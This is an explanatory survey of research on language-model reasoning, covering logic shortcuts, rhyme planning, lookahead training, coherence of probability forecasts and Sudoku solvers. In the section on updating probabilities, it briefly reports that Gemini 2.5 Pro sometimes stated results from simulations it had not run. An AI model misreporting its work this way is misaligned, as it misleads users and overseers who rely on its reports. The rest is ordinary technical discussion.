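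### True or false by counting rules

A model can also learn a shortcut that works on its own test questions. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built SimpleLogic, a set of logic problems that each list some facts about Alice, some rules and a query. For example, a problem might state that Alice is calm, that calm people are kind, and that people who are both kind and tall are proud. "Kind" is then true because it follows from the first two statements, while "proud" counts as false because nothing establishes that Alice is tall.

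These problems are far easier than SAT. Forward chaining solves them by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts and repeating. The researchers set the weights of BERT, a transformer from 2018, by hand so that each layer performed one round. This version correctly answered every problem that needed up to ten rounds. They then trained ordinary BERT models on examples that needed at most six rounds.

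They generated the examples in two ways. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The answer-first method decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but with different frequencies. Each dataset had 560,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of rounds of reasoning required.

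| Training problems | Test problems | 0 rounds | 3 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answer-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

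A model that had learned forward chaining would score the same on all of these tests. BERT had instead learned what Zhang and colleagues call statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so more statements tend to be true when there are more rules. The answer was "true" for 50% of rule-first problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Rules with more conditions apply less often, so the average length of the rules also correlates with the answer.

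To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers selected rule-first problems so that, up to 80 rules, the count did not help predict the answer. The original model's accuracy on six-round problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on answer-first problems, up from 57.3%. The count therefore explains part of the failure. The rest presumably comes from other features, which the experiment does not identify.

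Cleaning the data doesn't scale well. To balance the rule count, the researchers had to generate ten times as many problems as they kept. Balancing three features at once would take at least 56 times as many, even for a single combination of their values.

BERT reads the whole problem at once and gives a single answer, so generating text from left to right did not contribute to this failure. Here the critics' complaint applies to any training that rewards average accuracy on a sample of problems, not just next-token prediction. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) makes this broader argument about the leading systems of mid-2025. It attributes their unsound deductions to statistical learning itself and calls for training methods that aim for correctness on every possible input.

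We can conclude less about current models from the SimpleLogic results, because BERT is small and could not write out its steps. Pan and colleagues trained transformers on written searches, and these models did handle a change of random distribution. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that adding written reasoning to the training data let transformers generalize on artificial logic tasks where they otherwise struggled. Training on written steps scores the model on each step as well as the verdict, so counting rules is no longer enough to score well.

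### A rhyme chosen before the line

Next-token training rewards looking ahead whenever a later word helps to predict an earlier one. In "an accountant", for example, the article depends on the noun that follows it. Interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a network, investigates whether models look ahead in this way.

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before the second line began, though they had expected the model to find a rhyme only on reaching the end of the line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and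 no longer rhymed.

These interventions show that the early activity influenced the words that followed, which detecting the activity alone would not show. But Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the future word. They tested for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

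Backward planning occurred over a distance of one word, from a noun to the article before it. When the 14-billion-parameter model completed "Someone who handles financial records is", its internal activity for "accountant" made it write "an". It chose "an" in more than 80% of similar sentences that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the activity for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying it fivefold corrected many errors.

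Couplets gave a weaker result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced its representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The model carried the new sound forward, but the words leading up to the rhyme did not suit that sound any better than the original words did.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing is partly responsible. If the model predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized for that one token, and the training program then supplies "an". The model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly, so training does less to teach it to plan.

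Further studies in 2026 disagree about how common planning is:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports both forward and backward planning for rhymes across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three model families, more easily in larger models. But when they altered that activity, only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 proved to depend on it.
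- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no rhyme plan at the line break in small open models, even with a test that did not rely on Anthropic's method. These models seemed to choose the rhyme as they wrote it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. Model size also matters, because the clearest effects come from the larger models. This evidence refutes the idea that training on next tokens can only produce models that look one token ahead. But a rhyme is a single target that many different lines can reach, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can plan a timetable, where dozens of future choices constrain one another.

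### Training a model to look further ahead

If teacher forcing does too little to teach a model to look ahead, developers can change the training text, what the model is trained to predict, or the text it continues from.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the training text in *Looking beyond the next token*. In some examples, they inserted a piece of the later text, between special markers, just before a difficult choice. For a star graph, that piece is a later stretch of the path, without the first node or the requested end, so the model practises finding part of the route before it has to choose an arm.

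On five-node paths, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% with two arms and from 5% to 100% with 20 arms, even when the model wrote the path directly at test time. On ten-node paths with two arms, accuracy was still about 50% when the model wrote the path directly, but rose to 91% when it first wrote a section of the route for itself. The same training also helped models trace an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable points in a network. Accuracy on the largest problems reported rose from 27% to 48%.

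In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look ahead without writing anything. At selected points, the model feeds its internal state back into itself several times before choosing a token. Training compares these hidden steps with the next several correct tokens. Each hidden step can use information from all the others, so an estimate of a later token can change the choice of the next one. The researchers compared this "latent lookahead" with ordinary training and with adding blank tokens that give the model extra computation. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

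| Task | Ordinary training | Blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (multi-step reasoning questions) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The gain on full Sudoku is large, but the model still gets almost two in three grids wrong, and its performance on mazes barely improves. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting future tokens, because the hidden steps run one after another and so allow longer chains of computation than the same number of blank tokens.

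Neither method makes the model continue from its own mistakes during training. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) does this with short samples. The model writes several eight-token continuations of a real text, and a frozen copy of the original model turns each one into a list of numbers that summarizes its content. Training rewards continuations whose summaries resemble that of the real text and penalizes those that are too similar to one another. The fine-tuned model is still autoregressive, despite the method's name.

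On programming tasks, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning that used test results as the reward. It also predicted unseen text better than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas reinforcement learning made those predictions worse. But a text can resemble a correct one and still violate its constraints. For example, a timetable with one clash may have almost the same summary as a valid one.

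Reinforcement learning can reward validity directly, but a reward alone may teach little. On a star graph, the reward shows only whether the model chose the right arm, and ordinary training already provides that information by showing the correct first node. GPT-2 Large stayed at chance when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it on that node alone. Writing out intermediate steps can help, because the model can then reach the answer through a series of simple moves. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer, rewarded only for its final answer, can learn to follow a chain of links one written step at a time. The proof holds only if enough of the training problems have short chains. Similarly, Frydenlund's models needed shorter arms before they could learn longer ones.

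## Probabilities and facts: do separate answers agree with each other?

A puzzle's constraints all appear in one prompt. The answers to everyday questions also constrain one another, but people often ask those questions in separate conversations. Suppose a model tells one person that a bill has a 60% chance of passing and tells another that it has a 50% chance of failing. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but they cannot both be right because the two probabilities add up to 110%.

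Within one conversation, the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones, so it can make them consistent. Separate conversations share only the trained weights. The chain rule relates the probabilities of tokens within one text, so it does not require answers in two different texts to agree.

Even a perfect sampler can give contradictory answers in separate conversations. If it named Ana's day in one conversation and Cam's in another, the two independent draws would conflict half the time. Stated probabilities can avoid this conflict, because the model can assign a 50% chance to each of the two valid schedules in every conversation. Many tests therefore use stated probabilities.

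Training does little to directly encourage a model's separate answers to agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that standard training scores each answer separately, whether it rewards matching a reference text or pleasing a judge, so the score doesn't compare answers to related questions. Agreement can still emerge if the training data are regular and broad enough, but only as a by-product.

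### Betting against a forecaster

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. One way to test this is to look for bets that would profit whatever happens. Suppose a model assigns 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. A trader who sells a contract paying $1 on each outcome at those prices collects $1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps $0.10. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader would profit by buying both contracts instead.

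A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins in every outcome. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities used to set the odds are incoherent, so checking for one can test coherence even when the events are years away.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind. GPT-4o turned 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 written from news articles into groups of logically related questions. Each model answered every question in a separate query, and ten checks compared the answers. The table shows five of the checks, with violation rates for OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on the website questions. The last two columns give the correlation, across models, between violations and forecasting error. Error is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference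 between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

| Check | Rule | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with error, website questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
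| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

To measure the size of a violation, Paleka and colleagues calculated the trader's guaranteed profit in a market whose payouts depend on the logarithms of the probabilities. Mismatches near 0 and 1 then count for more. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is

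−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The pair 0.6 and 0.5 adds up to 1.1 and scores 0.010, close to the researchers' threshold for a violation. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 adds up to 0.90, which is also 0.10 away from 1, but it scores 0.057. A second measure allows for noise by comparing the answers with those of a coherent forecaster that estimates each probability from a limited number of simulations.

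Across all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. Consistency checks could therefore help identify inaccurate forecasters before any outcomes are known. But the researchers tested few models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation does not show that consistency improves accuracy.

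They tested that possibility by building a forecaster that adjusts its own answers. It generates a related question, gets the model's probabilities for both questions, and replaces them with the coherent pair that would earn the trader the largest guaranteed profit. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45. With GPT-4o mini, adjusting for negation made the answers more consistent on the negation check, and repeating the adjustment helped further. But it did not reliably improve results on the other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

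Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and these are adjusted to 0.55 and 0.45 so that they sum to 1. If the event happens, the squared errors add up to 0.41 for the original pair and 0.405 for the adjusted pair. If it doesn't, the totals are 0.61 and 0.605. The adjusted pair is better in both cases, but only by 0.005. The improvement is also guaranteed only for the pair as a whole. Someone who asked just the first question gets a worse forecast when the event happens, because 0.55 is further from 1 than 0.6 is.

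Coherent forecasts can also be useless. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

### A pattern that people share

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared models' errors with human ones. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two LLaMA-2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about the English weather and half about politics. The models separately estimated the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". The researchers then added and subtracted these estimates in ways that should give zero, for example:

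P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

When people make such estimates, the result is close to zero if the formula has equal numbers of plus and minus terms. It is above zero if the formula has one extra plus term, as here, and about twice as far above zero if it has two. All four models showed a similar pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

A theory of human judgement called the Bayesian sampler explains the pattern. It proposes that people imagine a few cases and then move their estimate towards 50%, because a few cases are weak evidence. Suppose this turns an underlying probability θ into 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 fit the formula exactly (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0), but the person reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, which give 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10. A formula with two more plus terms than minus terms would give 0.20. The theory's upper limits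 are 0.5 for one extra plus term and 1 for two, the same results as answering 50% every time.

Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that autoregressive training produces a similar pull towards the middle. That pull could not explain the 0.6 and 0.5 pair, however, because the same formula gives an event and its negation 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, which always add up to 1. Violations of the negation rule need a different explanation, such as random variation or a response to the wording.

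### Recent models, asked separately and together

Models from 2026 still contradict themselves, some far more than others. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, every model answered 14 related questions in separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar then computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee from each model's answers. On this scale, the 0.6 and 0.5 pair scores 0.05.

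The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference. Forecasting errors differed much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also affected GPT-OSS-120B's coherence. A user's uninformed guess of "around 70%" was among the most damaging, and even a mention of having coffee that morning had an effect.

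When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would cause. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect with questions about future events. Across separate conversations, the three models they tested gave probabilities open to a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So the stronger models could apply the rules of probability when the context included their earlier answers.

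Having the information in view is not always enough, because some answers also require computation. Filbry and colleagues gave models the results of experiments on fictional proteins and asked them to update their probabilities. Their answers were far from correct without written reasoning, but almost exact with it when a formula gave the answer. Harder cases required a simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could execute code, it ran the simulations and came close to the correct probabilities.

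Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on the law of total probability, which says that an overall probability must equal the weighted average over the possible circumstances. One item concerns a factory closure and a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The chance that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

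0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The models had to infer each of these values from past reports in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its weighted averages by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The largest average gap, for Claude Haiku 5.5, is equivalent to about nine percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The gaps were close to zero on most straightforward calculations, and larger when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

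Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate contradictions that persist from those caused by unstable answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from variation between wordings, while much of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap. Longer reasoning did not predict greater coherence, and the two most coherent models wrote the least. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a contradiction can warn that an answer may be unreliable.

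Negation remains difficult for some models. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the totals of the model's stated probabilities were off by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead read the probabilities from the model's first output token, the average error was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. They also cite a study in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

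### Facts, paraphrases and reversals

Consistency is simpler to test with facts, because a model should give the same answer however someone words the question. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on ParaRel, a collection of facts with several wordings each, released in 2021. They sampled 16 answers to each question and treated the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Rewording a question changed this share by 16 percentage points on average.

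Another test compared two-step questions with easier versions that supplied the first step. For example, "Who is married to the director of this film?" becomes easier if the question names the director. The model's confidence should not fall on the easier version, but it did in 31% of cases.

The reversal curse is a failure to use a learned fact in the opposite direction. A model that has learned "Mara Venn composed the town's anthem" may be unable to answer "Who composed the town's anthem?" Next-token prediction offers an explanation, since training on that sentence teaches the model to predict the anthem from the name, not the reverse. Not every sentence has a valid reversal, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes, so a fair test must specify the correct inverse relation.

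Training the model to restore the hidden name can remove the failure. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that this produces a single representation of the fact. Their measurements suggest that the network stores the two directions as separate entries, so the answers agree because the model has learned both rather than deriving one from the other.

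Larger models tend to be more consistent, but scale does not guarantee consistency. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares models' answers to whole questions with their answers when the same questions are broken into steps. The two answers matched more often in larger models, but even among the most accurate models, agreement reached only 59.7% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which compares the facts that models give to different demographic groups, shows no clear trend in consistency with model size or release date. Consistent answers are also not a reliable sign of accuracy. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the models whose answers changed least when questions were paraphrased were often among the less accurate.

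### Repairing a set of answers

A program can collect many answers and look for the smallest change that makes them agree. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes two systems that do this, BeliefBank and ConCoRD. Both use a weighted MaxSAT solver, which looks for a way to label each statement true or false so that the rules and answers it violates have the lowest total weight.

Suppose a model is 95% confident that an albatross is a bird and 60% confident that it is not an animal. If the rules state that all birds are animals, one answer has to change. The solver weights each answer by the model's confidence, so it changes the second (0.60) rather than the first (0.95), which is correct. But if the model had been 99% confident that an albatross is not an animal, the solver would have changed the first answer to "not a bird", making the two answers consistent but both false.

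In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026), the language model helps repair contradictions. When a new answer conflicts with earlier ones, the solver identifies the conflicting statements and the model proposes a revision. The system first tries changing only the newest answer, and it accepts a revision only if the solver finds that all the statements can be true together.

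Such repairs can produce large gains when the reasoner has reliable facts and rules. In *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered only 43.9% of 180 questions about a formal knowledge base. It was often too cautious about claims that the facts ruled out. A simple request to repair the answers raised the score to 81.7%, and feedback giving only the logical reasoner's verdict raised it to 97.8%. When a corrective hint was added to the verdict, the score reached only 67.2%. Because a reasoner of this kind also produced the answer key, the gain shows how useful a trusted reasoner can be, not that the model became better at noticing its own contradictions.

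Another approach is to train the model on the logical relations themselves. LoCo-LMs, described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), are trained to make their beliefs comply with given constraints. Pres and colleagues propose a general version in which the usual training objective also includes a consistency score for groups of answers. A model could satisfy a consistency target alone by giving vague answers that never conflict, so they keep the usual training for accuracy and helpfulness. They acknowledge that enforcing consistency might make a model too rigid in tasks where context should change the answer.

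### No single model of the world, or noisy reports of one?

When a model contradicts itself between conversations, one common interpretation is that it has no single picture of the world behind its answers. Another is that it has one but reports it with noise, as people do.

Random noise does not explain the most careful recent results. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so repeating a question rarely removed the contradiction. In several of Potash's models, gaps persisted through rewording. The models also did not share one human-like bias. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its weighted averages, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the percentages that 19 models assigned to opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" came closer to adding up to 100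 than human ratings did.

Matta and colleagues explain that inconsistent answers mean either that the underlying beliefs conflict or that the reports misrepresent them. Filbry and colleagues favour the first interpretation and attribute the contradictions to the lack of a lasting common representation across conversations. The separate storage of a fact and its reversal fits this view. But a test that only compares answers cannot show which interpretation is right. An irrelevant remark about coffee, for example, might affect only how the model converts an estimate into a number.

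*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu and Yan, 2025) offers some support for the second interpretation. The probabilities Zhu and Yan extracted from models' internal representations were more coherent than the models' stated probabilities, and were close to the true values. However, their method imposes the addition rule during extraction, so some of the coherence comes from the method.

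The evidence shows that the answers are not all exact readings from one fixed probability distribution, but models could still have shared knowledge behind their answers. People contradict themselves too, and we do not conclude that they have no view of the world. Next-token prediction alone is unlikely to explain the inconsistency, since models that all write one token at a time differed a hundredfold in coherence. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their probabilities, so that each new conversation can start from the earlier ones.

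## Sudoku: does the architecture or the training decide the result?

A standard Sudoku is a constraint satisfaction problem with 81 variables, one for each cell of a 9×9 grid. Each cell takes a digit from 1 to 9, and every row, column and 3×3 box must contain all nine digits. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the rules require 810 pairs of cells to differ. The printed digits, called clues, allow only one solution. Ordinary search programs have solved such puzzles for decades. Researchers use the puzzles to compare neural networks because they can give different kinds of network the same rules and count the correct grids.

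### Kona against five language models

In February 2026, Logical Intelligence reported on a public demonstration of Kona, its energy-based model. Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, in 313 milliseconds on average. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 2% overall, and GPT-5.2 did best with 6.9%. The language models often wrote hundreds of tokens of analysis and then gave a grid with a repeated digit. Their answers cost about $11,000, compared with $4 for the nearly 13,000 puzzles that Kona solved.

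Kona produces a complete candidate grid, computes its energy and revises only the parts that break the rules. Digits are hard to change gradually because there is no digit between 3 and 4. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) explains that Kona therefore represents its draft as lists of continuous numbers. Kona can estimate the gradient to find which small change to those numbers lowers the energy fastest, then adjust the draft that way. The company says Kona can also score unfinished drafts, so it can locate a fault before completing the grid.

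The company sells Kona, and its launch announcement called the model "the first credible signs of AGI". It also named Yann LeCun, whose argument about accumulating errors came up earlier, as chair of the company's research board. The company's stake in the result is a reason to look closely at the design of the comparison.

Kona's training is the main difficulty in telling whether its architecture decided the result. Logical Intelligence says it did not fine-tune the language models on Sudoku or train Kona on solved puzzles. It says Kona instead "learns the constraint structure", but does not explain from what. A footnote describes a separate experiment in which Kona trained on solutions with half the digits hidden and still learned the rules. However, half the digits are plenty to learn the rules from. With random hiding, any two cells are both visible in about a quarter of the grids. Across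 300 half-hidden grids, two unrelated cells would show the same digit about ten times, while two cells in the same row never would. TWiT.tv's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an interview with the company's chief strategy officer, also describes energy-based models as trained for a particular task. So Kona had learned Sudoku specifically, while the general models it was compared with had no special preparation.

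Logical Intelligence also switched off code execution, because a language model would otherwise write a short search program and run it. Logical Intelligence's demonstration page, *KONA 1.0*, calls this cheating. But the ban affects the two sides unequally, because Kona's software already scores a draft, changes it and scores it again, whereas a language model without code can only revise in writing. The language models also had at most about 90 seconds.

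The demonstration is decent evidence that general language models of early 2026 were bad at hard Sudoku without tools. It doesn't show why, because the two sides differed in architecture, training and running time. Logical Intelligence nevertheless concludes that neither more computation nor "seeing more sudoku puzzles" could solve the problem. The claim about seeing more puzzles is easy to test by training an autoregressive model on Sudoku.

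### Training on a solver's order

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues had already done so in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024). They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million puzzles, using ordinary next-token prediction. For each empty cell, the model wrote three tokens: the row, the column and the digit. The results depended heavily on the order in which the training text listed the cells.

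| Order of cells in the training text | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| Solver's order | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Solver's order, plus beam search | 98.0% | 94.2% |

The solver's order came from a program that applies seven strategies people use, easiest first, and never guesses. One is the naked pair. If two cells in a row can each hold only 3 or 7, no other cell in that row can hold either digit. Five of the seven strategies, including this one, only rule digits out. The training text listed only the digits the program filled in, so the network had to work out the eliminations internally. Shah and colleagues could read the remaining possibilities for each cell from the network's internal activity.

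In a fixed order, the first empty cell may depend on a long chain of deductions through the rest of the grid, which the model must complete before it writes any digits. In the solver's order, the model needs fewer deductions to get each digit from the ones already written. Writing the star-graph paths backwards had the same effect.

Finding the next cell was harder for the model than filling it. When the solver pointed to the next cell each time, the model wrote the correct digit in 99.0% of cases. The same hints barely helped the model trained in random order, whose accuracy rose from about 52% to 54.6%. Beam search recovers much of the loss without hints or a checker. It uses only the model's own probabilities to keep several of the most probable partial answers after each token (five, for the result in the table) and return the most probable complete one.

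General models had trouble with single digits too. In *Sudoku Sage*, Gillespie, Serov and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for just one move on a given grid. Its moves were usually correct when few cells were empty, but accuracy fell sharply on emptier grids. When the model was wrong, it had either failed to deduce a digit or picked a cell whose digit wasn't yet easy to deduce. It couldn't have been building on its own earlier mistakes, because it wrote only one move.

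Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 3,000 puzzles, giving them four solved examples before each one. Neither model solved any. A small autoregressive model with the right training therefore beat two far larger ones by about as much as Kona beat its competitors, which makes it hard to attribute Kona's lead to its architecture alone.

The result contradicts the claim that more Sudoku puzzles cannot help. But the researchers kept only puzzles that their program could solve without guessing, so the model never had to backtrack.

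### Letting the model choose the cell

A masked diffusion language model predicts all the empty cells at once, and a simple rule can then determine which prediction to keep, so the model doesn't need a solver to supply the order. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared three such rules on the puzzles from the earlier study.

The first rule picks a cell at random, and the second picks the cell whose most probable digit has the highest probability. The third picks the cell with the largest margin, which is the gap between its two most probable digits. Suppose the model gives cell A a 50% chance of being 3 and a 48% chance of being 7. It gives cell B a 45% chance of being 5 and at most a 10% chance of being any other digit. The second rule fills cell A, even though 7 is almost as likely as 3. The third fills cell B, because its margin is at least 35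 percentage points.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The harder puzzles require backtracking or a strategy that never appeared in training.

| Model | Order of filling | Ordinary test puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, 6 million parameters | Random | 6.88 | 3.62 |
| Masked diffusion, 6 million parameters | Highest probability | 18.51 | 9.44 |
| Masked diffusion, 6 million parameters | Largest margin | 89.49 | 49.88 |
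| Autoregressive, 42 million parameters | Solver's order | 87.18 | 32.57 |

All three diffusion results come from the same trained network. If its predictions were perfect, the chain rule would guarantee equally good results whatever order it filled the blanks in. The order matters because the network predicts some blanks much better than others, and the margin rule tends to choose those first.

Kim and colleagues present this as a win over an autoregressive model that had learned the right order, and the smaller diffusion model did win without being trained on a solver's order. On the ordinary puzzles, however, they used the autoregressive model's result without beam search. With beam search, that model solved 94.21%, more than the diffusion model did.

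The harder puzzles are the best evidence for the complaint about early commitment. The autoregressive model, which writes each digit once, failed on two thirds of them. But the diffusion model also kept every digit it filled in, and it failed on half. Neither model had been trained to undo choices, whereas Pan and colleagues' transformers had been trained to do so on logic formulas.

*Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trained a small extra network on 1,000 puzzles to choose the order in which a diffusion model with about a billion parameters fills in cells. The network's order beat both the margin rule and an order based on human solving methods.

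Scores from different collections of puzzles are not comparable. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier diffusion model, also with 6 million parameters, that used the highest-probability rule to solve 100% of another collection. On their own puzzles, the same rule solved 18.51%.

### Small networks that keep revising

Much of the recent work uses Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles with 1,000 for training and 422,786 for testing. Researchers expand the training set to about a million grids by making changes that keep each puzzle valid, such as relabelling the digits. Most of the solvers tested on it are recurrent: they apply the same layers repeatedly to an internal draft of the whole grid, and any digit can change until the last round.

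In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent solver around a learned energy function. The network computes the energy of the current draft, and the program moves the draft in the direction that lowers the energy, with a little noise added, until the energy's slope is nearly zero. With 1.8 million parameters, the system solved 99.4% of the test puzzles in one attempt, and 99.9% when it made five attempts and kept the one with the lowest energy.

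Two of their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, suggest that both the architecture and the training matter. In a simpler version of the system that solved 98.96% of puzzles, the researchers replaced energy descent with an ordinary learned update, and accuracy dropped to 60.05%. When they instead kept the energy but removed the part of the training objective that encourages drafts to settle when correct and keep moving when wrong, accuracy dropped even more, to 45.32%.

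Other recurrent solvers do about as well without an energy function. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, retrained or rebuilt several of them and compared them with CRAM, their learned version of an energy function that John Hopfield and David Tank designed in the 1980s.

| Solver | Uses an energy | Parameters | Puzzles solved | Training time |
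|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | No | 27 million | 54.62% | 1.2 hours |
| Tiny Recursive Model | No | 5 million | 85.73% | 2.5 hours |
| Equilibrium Reasoners | No | 5 million | 99.49% | 2.0 hours |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | No | 32,800 | 99.87% | 9.0 hours |
| Energy-Based Reasoners | Yes | 1.8 million | 99.85% | 2.8 hours |
| CRAM | Yes | 7,700 | 99.996% | 0.04 seconds |
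| CRAM with a hand-set weight | Yes | 1 | 100% | None |

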